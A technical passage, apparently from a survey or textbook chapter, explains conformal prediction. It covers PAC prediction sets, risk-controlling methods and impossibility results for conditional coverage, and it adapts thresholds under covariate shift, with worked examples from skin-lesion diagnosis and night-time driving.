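1. Choose ε and δ, and compute (1 − ε)^n, the chance of no misses. If this is above δ, the calibration set is too small and every set must list every answer.
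2. Otherwise add the chance of one miss, then of two, and so on, stopping before the total exceeds δ. The last number of misses included is m.
3. Sort the calibration scores and take the (n − m)-th smallest as q.
4. For a new input, list every answer that scores at most q.

For 99 lesions and ε = 0.1, the choices look like this:

| Misses allowed | Threshold | Chance that the error exceeds 10% | Average coverage |
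|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90th smallest score | 46% | 90% |
| 5 | 94th | 6.1% | 94% |
| 4 | 95th | 2.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 96th | 0.8% | 96% |
| 0 | 99th (the largest) | 0.003% | 99% |

The first row is the ordinary conformal threshold. With δ = 0.05, five misses are too many, so the rule allows four and takes the 95th smallest score. The rule fails in about 2.5% of calibration draws. Its failure rate cannot be closer to the permitted 5% because the number of misses must be a whole number.

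The drawback is larger sets, because coverage now averages 95% instead of 90%. The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 999 lesions, the rule allows 84 misses where the conformal threshold allows 99, and coverage averages 91.5%.

A clinic could also keep the ordinary threshold and collect enough calibration data to make a large shortfall in coverage unlikely. About 650 calibration examples give a 95% probability of at least 88% coverage. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), a paper on predicting which states a physical system can reach, also uses the Beta distribution to compute the calibration set size needed for a chosen confidence level.

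### The same rule as a confidence limit

The PAC rule also follows from a standard way to estimate a failure rate. If a fixed threshold misses 4 of 99 lesions, or 4.0%, the true error could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the largest true error at which 4 or fewer misses would have probability at least δ. For δ = 0.05, the limit is 9.0% for 4 misses, 10.3% for 5 and about 15% for 9. The PAC rule picks the lowest threshold whose upper limit is at most ε.

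Clopper-Pearson limits normally require a threshold fixed in advance, but here we choose the threshold after looking at the calibration scores. If we try many thresholds, one may look good by luck. However, the rule can go wrong only by stopping below q*. Since raising a threshold can only reduce the misses, this can happen only if the calibration set gives too few misses at q* itself. The limit therefore has to hold only at q*, and no correction for the number of thresholds is necessary.

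The protection doesn't cover choosing between networks on the same calibration set. In an exercise by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, an engineer compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one. Even the ordinary coverage guarantee then fails. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of networks. With ten networks, 99 lesions and δ = 0.05, each network is allotted 0.005, and the rule allows 2 misses instead of 4.

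Park and colleagues apply temperature scaling to the network, using separate data, before they set the threshold. Scaling never changes the order of the answers for one image, but it can change how answers for different images rank against each other, and a single threshold applies to them all. Suppose one image gets probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%, and another gets 33% for each of three answers. Any cutoff low enough to include the 25% answer for the first image also includes all three answers for the second. At T = 2 the first image's probabilities become 63%, 37% and 0%, while the second's do not change. A cutoff of 35% now includes two answers for the first image and none for the second. Whether such changes make the sets smaller overall has to be tested, and for one of the networks that Park and colleagues tried, scaling made them larger.

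### How many examples the guarantee needs

The smallest usable calibration set has n examples, where n is the smallest whole number for which (1 − ε)^n is at most δ. At that size the rule allows no misses, so q is the largest calibration score. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is 29, compared with 9 for the ordinary conformal threshold. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, n is 1,146.

A more general tool from learning theory needs far more data for the same guarantee. The bound of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis (VC) limits the gap between the error on a sample and the true error for every rule in a family at once. It depends on the family only through the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the family can separate in every possible way. For thresholds the dimension is 1. A threshold can place a single score on either side, but with two scores it can never include the higher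 one and exclude the lower. In the version that Park and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ calibration error + √( (ln(2n) + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

With 20,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.00001, the square root in the VC bound is 3.5 percentage points, so the bound cannot prove an error below 1% even for a threshold with no calibration misses. Park and colleagues could not get valid sets from the VC bound in an ImageNet test with these values. The binomial rule allows roughly 140 misses with the same values and a 1% error limit.

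Vovk's simpler bound lies between the two. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can be from its expected value, and replaces the square root with √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

| Bound (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.00001, no misses) | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 1,146 |
| Hoeffding | about 57,600 |
| VC | about 271,000 |

The VC bound requires the most examples partly because it holds for all thresholds at once, although only q* matters. The larger difference, between Hoeffding and the binomial, arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much variation in the number of misses as there would be at a true error of 50%. The standard deviation of the observed error is 0.5/√n at that error, but only about 0.1/√n at a true error of 1%. As a result, the Hoeffding and VC requirements grow with 1/ε², while the binomial requirement is close to ln(1/δ)/ε.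 Halving ε doubles the number of examples for the binomial rule and at least quadruples it for the other two.

In all three cases, making δ much smaller raises the requirement comparatively little. Reducing δ by a factor of 5,000, from 0.05 to 0.00001, raises the binomial requirement less than fourfold, because that requirement depends on δ only through its logarithm.

### What the PAC guarantee requires

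The binomial calculation needs independent examples, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose only 100 lesions exist, and we draw 99 at random for calibration and keep the last one as the new case. The lesions are exchangeable, so the ordinary guarantee of 90% holds. But once the 99 are drawn, the set either contains the remaining lesion's diagnosis or doesn't, so coverage is 100% in nine out of ten draws and zero in the others. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain that exchangeability alone does not ensure that the distribution of calibration scores is close to that of future scores. In a clinic, independence is more likely to fail because several photographs show the same patient. Ninety-nine photographs of 33 patients contain less information than photographs of 99 patients, so the rule would overstate how certain the clinic can be.

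Splitting the data into training and calibration sets also matters more here than it did for the average guarantee. Full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate answer, has average coverage of at least 1 − ε, as the split version does, but Bian and Barber proved that it has no general PAC guarantee. For any data distribution in which no single input has positive probability, some training algorithm gives coverage close to zero on a share of training sets that approaches ε as the data grow. By contrast, CV+, which trains several networks on overlapping parts of the data, has an error of at most about 2ε with high probability if each part is large.

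The result rules out a universal guarantee, but these training algorithms are artificial, so it does not show that full conformal prediction is unreliable in practice. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liang and Barber that the guarantee holds for full conformal prediction when the training algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that a small change in the data hardly changes its predictions. Split conformal prediction does not need this condition, and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives new proofs of its guarantee and extends them to approximate guarantees for groups.

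### Errors that differ in cost

So far every miss has counted the same, but leaving out a melanoma is worse than leaving out a mole. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, replace the count of misses with a loss, a number for how bad a set is when the truth is y. In our example the loss could be 1 for a set that omits a melanoma, 0.1 for a set that omits any other true diagnosis, and 0 otherwise. When the answer is a region of an image, such as a tumour, the loss could be the share of the tumour's pixels that the set leaves out. The risk is the average loss over future cases, and ε now stands for the highest acceptable risk.

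The method requires that adding answers to a set never increases its loss. For each threshold, it uses the calibration losses to compute an upper confidence limit on the risk. It then selects the lowest threshold for which the limit is below ε there and at every higher threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk at the selected threshold is at most ε. The proof is the same as for missed answers. The method can fail only if the limit is too low at the one threshold where the risk equals ε.

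The set size depends on how tight the confidence limit is. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit equal to the average calibration loss plus √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this adds 3.9 percentage points, so to prove a risk of at most 10% the average calibration loss must be below 6.1%. Bates and colleagues present this limit only as an illustration and recommend one by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that becomes tighter when the losses vary little. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, they advise always using the exact binomial limit, which gives the PAC rule again.

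Some losses, such as the share of listed diagnoses that are wrong, can rise or fall as the set grows. Learn then Test, a method from 2021, covers these cases. For each candidate threshold, the engineer tests the hypothesis that the risk is above ε, and corrects for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold for which this hypothesis is rejected has a risk of at most ε.

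Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, gives an average guarantee instead. As Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, describe it, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which

(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ℓ_i is the loss on calibration example i and B is the largest possible loss. In effect, the new case enters the average with the worst loss it could have. When the loss counts misses and n = 99, the condition is (m + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so m can be at most 9, which is the ordinary conformal threshold.

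| Method | What it limits | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Missed answers | On average over calibration sets |
| PAC rule | Missed answers | With probability 1 − δ |
| Conformal risk control | Bounded losses that never rise as the set grows | On average over calibration sets |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | The same losses | With probability 1 − δ |
| Learn then Test | Bounded losses of any kind | With probability 1 − δ |

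High-probability guarantees are the relevant ones for a clinic that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for years. An average guarantee suits an organisation that recalibrates often or at many sites, because good and bad calibration sets can offset each other.

### A Bayesian reading

Even the PAC guarantee is about the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn. It does not give the probability that the clinic's own threshold is good enough, given its 99 scores. Snell and Griffiths try to supply that probability. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes on an astronaut who would rather know how reliable his own spacecraft is than how reliable spacecraft are on average in an imaginary population.

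In their method, the risk is the area under a curve that plots the losses of all future cases, sorted from smallest to largest, against their positions between 0 and 1. The calibration set gives n heights on this curve but not their positions. Estimating an area from a few points is called quadrature, and Bayesian quadrature expresses the uncertainty about the curve as a probability distribution.

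The unknown positions divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, U_1 to U_{n+1}. If the examples are independent and the losses have no ties, all ways of dividing the line are equally likely, whatever the distribution of the losses. This is called a Dirichlet distribution. Snell and Griffiths then assume the worst about the curve inside each gap, that it immediately jumps to the next known loss, or to B in the last gap. This gives an upper bound on the risk:

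L⁺ = U_1 ℓ_(1) + … + U_n ℓ_(n) + U_{n+1} B

Here ℓ_(1) to ℓ_(n) are the calibration losses in increasing order. With three losses of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and a maximum of 1, each gap averages a quarter, so L⁺ averages (0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.425. This average is the left side of the rule for conformal risk control. Snell and Griffiths instead use the whole distribution of L⁺ and choose the lowest threshold at which L⁺ is at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

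With m missed answers, L⁺ is the sum of m + 1 gaps, which follows a Beta(m + 1, n − m) distribution. The probability that L⁺ exceeds ε is the same binomial sum as before, so the method again allows 4 misses for 99 lesions.

The method can make a difference for graded losses. In one experiment, Snell and Griffiths chose sets of labels for photographs that each show several objects, and the loss was the share of objects missed. They drew 10,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each and set δ to 0.05.

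| Method (2025 experiment) | Splits with risk above the limit | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.8% | 2.93 labels |
| Risk-controlling sets with Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Bayesian quadrature | 5.1% | 3.04 |

Conformal risk control limits only the average over splits, so the first row does not show a fault in it. The comparison with risk-controlling sets is less fair, because it uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the tighter bound that Bates and colleagues recommend. The tighter bound would probably reduce the saving of half a label. Bayesian quadrature can also be very cautious. In a simulation with only 10 calibration examples, it exceeded the risk limit in 0.11% of trials, when 5% was acceptable.

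Angelopoulos and Bates point out that Bayesian predictors such as Bayesian neural networks depend on many assumptions that nobody can check. Snell and Griffiths avoid most of these assumptions by modeling the losses instead of the network. They still assume that future cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that B is the largest possible loss.

They also describe their bound as valid for any prior. It does hold for any belief about the shape of the curve between the observed points. But the Dirichlet distribution describes the gaps before anyone has seen the losses, and the method keeps using it afterwards, which Bayes's rule would not always allow. For example, if a network misses 4 of 99 lesions, the method gives a 97.5% probability that the error is at most 10%. A doctor with strong earlier evidence that the network misses half of all cases should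 arrive at a much lower probability.

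## Proofs that no method can guarantee every individual case

Even with a PAC guarantee, coverage is an average over the clinic's patients, so the overall figure doesn't show whether some groups have much lower coverage. Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the patients belong to a group with 50% coverage. That group accounts for 50 of the 100 misses, and coverage among the other 900 patients is 850/900, or 94.4%.

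A patient would rather have conditional coverage, which means coverage for people with the same input x:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − ε for every x.

The probability here is over the calibration set and the true answer, since two lesions that look identical can have different diagnoses.

Keeping prediction sets small can make coverage less even. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the input and the answer are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The input is useless for prediction, so the sensible 90% interval is −1.64 to 1.64 for every input. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the input-answer pairs is a disc of radius 2.15. The prediction interval for each input is a slice of this disc, so the intervals shrink as inputs get farther from zero and rarer. Coverage is about 97% at x = 0 and 56% at x = 2. Beyond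 2.15 in either direction, the interval is empty and coverage is zero.

### Why no method can cover every input

Lei and Wasserman proved that a method with conditional coverage for every distribution must give intervals of infinite length when the inputs are continuous. Vovk adapted their proof and extended it to classification, where such a method must include each possible answer in the set with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every input. Its sets are therefore on average no smaller than those of a network with random scores.

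The proof compares two populations that we cannot tell apart using the available data. Assume that a method has 90% conditional coverage in every population, but for some photographs of obvious moles it includes melanoma in its prediction set in only 80% of data draws.

1. Pick a collection of these photographs so rare that the labelled data will almost certainly contain none of them. If the collection has a probability of one in a million, the chance that 1,000 examples include even one is 0.1%.
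2. Imagine a second population that is identical except that every lesion in this collection is a melanoma.
3. In at least 99.9% of draws, the data could equally have come from either population. In the second population the method therefore lists melanoma for these photographs in at most about 80.1% of draws.
4. Melanoma is now the true diagnosis for all of them, so coverage there is about 80%. This contradicts the assumption.

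The method must therefore list melanoma at least 90% of the time even for obvious moles, and the same argument applies to every other diagnosis. When the answer is a number, the answers in the second population are spread over an enormous range, so any interval of fixed length misses nearly all of them.

The theorem concerns inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly. If the input were a form with ten yes-or-no questions, there would be only 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a clinic could calibrate on earlier patients who gave the same answers. The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but in practice no two patients' photographs are identical, and the proof requires only a collection of images that probably won't appear in the data.

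These results rule out a proof of even coverage that holds for all distributions, but they don't show that a particular network has uneven coverage. Lei and Wasserman's own method guarantees coverage on average with a finite sample. Its coverage also becomes even across inputs as the data grow if the distribution is smooth enough, which means roughly that similar inputs have similar chances of each answer. A finite dataset can't confirm that smoothness, for the same reason that it can't rule out the second population.

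### Giving up on small groups does not help enough

A natural compromise is to guarantee coverage only for groups above a minimum size. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, its error rate would be 0.5%/10%, or 5%.

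They proved that no method can do much better when inputs are continuous. Its intervals can be, on average, at most 5% shorter than the shortest intervals with 99.5% coverage. For normally distributed errors, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes an interval 43% longer. The clinic with 99 lesions and ε = 0.1 would need 99% coverage overall, so its threshold would be its largest calibration score.

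Coverage is difficult to guarantee for every group because "every group" includes groups nobody would think of. No photograph appears twice, so the data cannot rule out that each one has a single fixed diagnosis. In that case, the patients whose prediction sets missed the true diagnosis would form a group definable by their photographs. If they made up 5% of all patients, adding an equal number of covered patients would produce a group with a tenth of the population and only 50% coverage.

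Barber and colleagues also used VC dimension to study how small the family of groups must be for useful sets to be possible. If the family's VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples in the smallest group, a modified split conformal method works well. It computes a threshold for each group and gives each patient the largest threshold among the groups that contain the patient. If the dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the total number of labelled examples, any method whose guarantee relies only on exchangeability must produce sets as large as those from the crude method.

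Even a simple family of groups can be too rich for images. One example is the family in which each group contains all photographs within some distance of a given photograph, measured pixel by pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so this family has VC dimension 150,529. By the theorem, 75,000 labelled examples would not be enough. Coverage for "patients like this one" is therefore realistic only when each patient is described by a few measurements or similarity is defined much more coarsely.

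*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a local guarantee, which holds for patients drawn at random from the neighbourhood of one chosen patient. It requires recomputing the prediction rule for each chosen patient, so no single rule has the guarantee around every patient.

### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

Guarantees are much easier to obtain for a few groups named in advance. The engineer sorts the calibration examples into these groups and computes a threshold for each. The ordinary rank argument then applies within every group.

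The categories can be the possible answers, such as "melanoma" and "mole". To decide whether to include melanoma in a patient's set, the method compares its score with a threshold computed only from the calibration patients who have melanoma. It does the same for moles. At least 90% of patients with melanoma will then have it in their set, on average over calibration sets. This corrects the kind of imbalance in Sadinle and colleagues' example, where a rare class had 9% coverage. The guarantee applies to patients who have melanoma. It doesn't give the chance that a patient whose set omits melanoma has the disease, which also depends on how common melanoma is.

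In Vovk's 2012 spam experiment, prediction sets with a single threshold and a target error of 5% missed 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight runs. With a separate threshold for each class, they missed about 5.1% of each, and the share of sets that listed both answers rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. But class thresholds don't even out errors across other groupings of the data. In the single-threshold runs, errors were also more than twice as common among messages with few dollar signs as among the rest, and correcting that would require a further split by number of dollar signs.

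The main drawback is the amount of calibration data needed, because the minimum of 9 examples at ε = 0.1, or 29 for a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05, now applies to each category. If a diagnosis makes up 1% of lesions, a clinic has to biopsy about 900 lesions to collect 9 examples of it, and 2,900 to collect 29. With only 9 examples, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage for that diagnosis would be below 80% in 13% of calibration draws. Vovk suggests at least about 100 examples per category, which here means 10,000 lesions.

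Combining attributes requires even more data. Four age bands, two sexes, six skin types and five body sites make 240 categories. At 100 lesions per category, that is 24,000 lesions if they were evenly spread, which they never are. Koole and colleagues had only a handful of malignant test images for each of the darkest skin types, which would be too few for a finite threshold at ε = 0.1.

### Coverage over a family of reweightings

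Separate thresholds need categories that don't overlap, but a patient can be over 60, have dark skin and send in a phone photograph. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by restating conditional coverage as a condition on weighted averages. Coverage is exactly 1 − ε at almost every input if and only if

E[ f(X) · ( 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − ε) ) ] = 0 for every weighting f.

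The term 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 when the set contains the true value Y and 0 otherwise. If f is constant, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage among patients over 60. The theorem rules out satisfying the condition for all f, so the engineer picks a limited family of functions.

The method replaces the single threshold with a function of the input from the same family. With two groups, the threshold might be 0.80, plus 0.05 for patients over 60 and 0.08 for phone photographs, so a patient in both groups gets 0.93. Quantile regression finds these numbers by minimizing the same kind of lopsided loss as before, which is 1 − ε for each unit a score is above its threshold and ε for each unit below.

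When the amount added for patients over 60 rises slightly, each covered patient in the group adds ε to the rate at which the loss changes, and each missed patient subtracts 1 − ε. These contributions balance at the minimum, so the missed share of the group is ε. This holds for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. To extend the result to the new patient, the method includes that patient in the regression and tries possible values for the unknown score. By exchangeability, the new patient is then no more likely to be missed than the other members of the group.

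For a collection of groups, coverage in each group G is at least 1 − ε. If the scores have no ties, it is at most

1 − ε + (number of groups) / ( (n + 1) · P(X ∈ G) ).

With ten groups, 999 calibration examples and a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the last term is 10 percentage points. Coverage for that group could then be anywhere from 90% to 100%, so the sets may be much larger than necessary. With 9,999 examples, the term falls to 1 point. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly the target coverage. Both versions' guarantees hold on average over calibration sets, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

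In 2023 Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on images of cells, where a network had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. The images came from separate laboratory experiments with slightly different conditions. A single threshold gave very uneven coverage across 14 experiments and four cell types, while their method gave close to 90% coverage in all of them. New images didn't have to be labeled with their experiment, because a second model estimated that from the image.

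They also tried a family too flexible for an exact guarantee, using data on crime rates in American communities. The method could still estimate how far its coverage would be from the target. It predicted coverage below the target for communities with older populations and above it for those with high incomes. At the two points they checked, the estimates agreed closely with coverage on test data.

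In simulations, enlarging the family with features unrelated to the answer made the intervals longer and increased the worst deviation in coverage. Once the family has as many free parameters as there are examples, the regression can fit every score and the set contains every answer, as in the impossibility result. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that engineers seldom know which family they need, and that the larger sets may be less useful. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups defined by input and answer together, such as melanomas on dark skin. Its error bound gets worse as the groups become smaller or more numerous, so it does not remove the need for data.

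### What average coverage implies about individuals

Average coverage does limit how many patients can be badly served. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any share δ of inputs,

P_X( conditional coverage ≥ 1 − ε/δ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is a share of patients, not of calibration sets. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of patients have conditional coverage of at least 50%. This follows from Markov's inequality, because if more than a tenth of patients each had a chance above 50% of being missed, the overall error would exceed 5%. Barber and colleagues used the same arithmetic in reverse for their crude solution.

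The bound is compatible with the impossibility result because it always leaves out some patients and gives no way to identify them. Lowering δ includes more patients but reduces the guaranteed coverage, which reaches zero at δ = ε. At ε = 0.1, the population described at the start of this section could have had 0% coverage in its worst-covered tenth without violating the bound.

These figures are also averages over calibration sets. For a clinic that calibrates once, Colombo adds an allowance γ to the error, and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−2nγ²) over patients and calibration sets together. With 5,000 calibration examples and γ = 0.02, the guaranteed coverage falls from 50% to 30%, and this holds for about 88% of cases.

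A second bound uses the variance of conditional coverage across inputs, V, which is zero if coverage is the same for everyone:

P_X( conditional coverage ≥ 1 − ε − √( V(1 − δ)/δ ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If nothing is known about V, one has to assume its largest possible value, ε(1 − ε), and the guaranteed coverage for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 is then only 30%. At this value of V, the second bound is never tighter than the first where either is informative, so it helps only if one can show that V is small.

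To estimate V, Colombo finds each input's nearest neighbours in a separate labelled sample and calculates the share whose prediction sets contain the true label. He tested four methods on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a 95% target and ten random splits.

| Method (CIFAR-10, 2026) | Coverage | Average set | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 94.7% | 5.1 classes | 0.007 |
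| Locally weighted | 93.0% | 4.9 | 0.008 |
| Scores scaled by local difficulty | 94.7% | 7.4 | 0.007 |
| RAPS | 94.9% | 5.4 | 0.007 |

Taken at face value, a variance of 0.007 raises the guaranteed coverage for 90% of images from 50% to 70%, or to 60% with Colombo's allowance of 0.1 for the calibration draw. But most of the measured variance is probably noise. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the sample size, rounded down, which is 8 if the experiment used all 60,000 images. Even if every image had exactly 95% coverage, shares computed from 8 neighbours would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The estimate therefore can't distinguish between the four methods, three of which were designed to adapt to the input.

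This kind of noise makes coverage look less even than it is, which is the safer error. Averaging over neighbours can cause the opposite error by hiding a badly covered image among well-covered ones. Colombo acknowledges that nobody can bound the estimator's error without further assumptions, and his experiments set that error to zero. The 70% is therefore an estimate, unlike the 50%, which is proved. Sets of five classes out of ten are also too large to be of much use, even if their coverage is even.

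### Whether average coverage is enough for safety

Barber and colleagues consider marginal coverage insufficient for many practical purposes, because a patient who gets a wrong prediction isn't helped by accurate predictions for other patients. Gibbs and colleagues give an example from drug discovery, where average coverage can hold even if the intervals are too narrow for the most promising compounds. Those are the compounds a company would act on, so the error rate among its decisions could be far above ε.

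The case for accepting marginal coverage, together with checks on named groups, is that the stronger guarantee does not exist and the checks need little data. If a tenth of patients have 50% coverage, as in the opening example, twenty labelled cases are enough to find the problem once someone suspects the group. At least six of the twenty will be misses 98% of the time with 50% coverage, but only about 1% of the time with 90% coverage. Marginal coverage with such checks seems adequate for sorting spam, or for a shortlist that a doctor reads alongside other evidence. Class thresholds can also protect the answer whose omission does the most harm, although checking for unequal effects on people requires looking at their decisions as well as at coverage.

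A coverage guarantee for named groups may not hold within a group that nobody has named. Koole and colleagues found lesions that nearly every method misclassified with high confidence. These patients may have in common only that their melanomas look like moles, and no age band or skin type identifies them. A class threshold for melanoma limits the share of melanomas that the prediction sets miss, but with ε = 0.1 the permitted misses could include all of these lesions. A developer can therefore support a claim about melanoma patients as a class, or about any group with enough calibration data, but has no distribution-free basis for telling one patient that their own set is 90% reliable.

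## Proofs and tests for data that change after calibration

Uneven coverage matters more when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold for a self-driving car's camera using 10,000 labelled images, 9,500 from daytime and 500 from night. The prediction sets miss the true label for 8% of the day images and 48% of the night images. The overall error is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 48% = 10%, which is within the limit of ε = 0.1. If the car then drives only at night, the error rises to 48%.

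The frequency of the inputs has changed, but the network and the right label for any given image have not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example and extends the PAC rule to such cases. The method needs labelled examples from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new.

### Keeping the examples that resemble new cases

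The importance weight of an input is how many times likelier it is in deployment than in calibration:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

For the car that drives only at night, each night image has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each day image has a weight of 0. If 60% of the new images were taken at night, the weights would be 0.6/0.05 = 12 for night images and 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.42 for day images.

The method uses these weights to turn the old calibration set into a smaller one that resembles the new data:

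1. Find b, the largest weight that any input can have.
2. For each calibration example, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the example if the number is at most w(x)/b.
3. Apply the PAC rule to the examples that remain.

The second step is rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann described in 1951. An input x enters the calibration set with frequency p_old(x) and stays with probability w(x)/b, so its frequency among the kept examples is proportional to

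p_old(x) · w(x)/b = p_new(x)/b.

The kept inputs therefore follow the new distribution. Their labels do too, because covariate shift doesn't change how labels depend on inputs. However many examples remain, they are independent draws from the new distribution, so the PAC rule holds for them.

On average, 1/b of the examples remain. For the night-only car, b is 20, so about 500 of the 10,000 examples remain, and these are the night images. For the car with 60% night images, b is 12, so about 833 examples remain, including all 500 night images and about 333 day images.

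The smaller calibration set makes the rule more conservative. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it allows about 950 misses in 10,000 examples, or 9.5%, but only 38 in 500, or 7.6%. The random numbers also affect the threshold, so two analysts with the same data can get different prediction sets, as Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. The failure probability δ covers this randomness.

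A simpler method keeps all the examples and lowers the error level to ε/b. No input becomes more than b times as frequent, so the error can grow at most b-fold, to ε. For b = 20, the error on the old data must be at most 0.5%. The rule again allows 38 misses, but these now include misses on day images, which don't matter to a car that drives at night. The sets are therefore often much larger than necessary.

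Neither method works if new inputs could not have occurred in the old data. For example, if the calibration population contained no night images, their weight would be infinite.

### Weighting every example

Weighted conformal prediction discards nothing and counts each calibration score in proportion to its weight. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. For a new input x, calibration example i gets the share

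w(x_i) / ( w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x) ).

The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the shares of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − ε. The new input also has a share, which is assigned to an infinite score. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. If the new input's share is above ε, the prediction set contains every possible answer.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction in 2019 on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift with known weights by resampling the data, and repeated the test on 5,000 random splits. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the correct weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split than it had without the shift.

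The variation grows because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted examples contain as much information is

(Σ w(x_i))² / Σ w(x_i)².

For the car with 60% night images, this comes to about 1,360, compared with the 833 that rejection sampling keeps. But the guarantee of weighted conformal prediction holds only on average over calibration sets.

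Pournaderi's 2026 paper adds a PAC guarantee to the weighted threshold. In one of its examples, a small group makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one, and nothing else changes. The largest weight is 21, so rejection sampling discards about 95% of the data. For ε = 0.05, Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the highest weights. That average is 5.2, so the bound in effect uses a fifth of the data.

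The weighted version can need more calibration data than rejection sampling. For ε = δ = 0.05 and b = 4, the simpler of Pournaderi's useful bounds requires at least 1,100 calibration examples to give a set smaller than the set of all answers. Rejection sampling would need about 240, because the PAC rule needs 59 kept examples at those values. His experiments use simulated shifts and four datasets from the UCI repository, so they don't test the method on current image networks or language models.

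### When the weights are uncertain

Deployers rarely know the weights. One way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns an input probability g of coming from the old data, the estimated weight is 1/g − 1, so an input with g = 0.2 has a weight of 4.

Because such estimates can be far off, Park and colleagues use them only to sort images into ten bins. For each bin, they compare the share of old images that fall in it with the share of new images that do. They estimate both shares from finite samples, so they compute confidence limits for each and combine these into an interval for the weight.

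For each candidate threshold, the method then assumes the least favourable weights within the intervals, which are the highest for calibration examples that the prediction set misses and the lowest for those it covers. If an example's weight is between 1.5 and 2.5 and b is 5, the method keeps the example with probability 50% if it is a miss and 30% if it is covered. More misses and fewer covered examples both raise the upper limit on the error, so no other weights in the intervals could give a higher limit. The method accepts the threshold only if this limit is at most ε. Half of δ allows for the chance that an interval is wrong, and the other half allows for the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

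This guarantee requires the old and new distributions to be constant within each bin, up to a tolerance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the right tolerance for their images, each of which the network represents as 2,048 numbers. They set it to 0.001, and the method also worked in their tests with a tolerance of zero.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that if nothing is known about the weights, any method with a finite-sample PAC guarantee must include almost every possible answer with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, which is 85% for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They propose a method whose guarantee becomes accurate as the sample grows, and report that it achieved its target coverage on data about HIV risk in South Africa, where the old data came from urban and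 rural communities and the new data from the edges of cities. This guarantee is weaker than a finite-sample one because a deployer can't tell from it whether a particular sample is large enough.

### Tests on nine shifts

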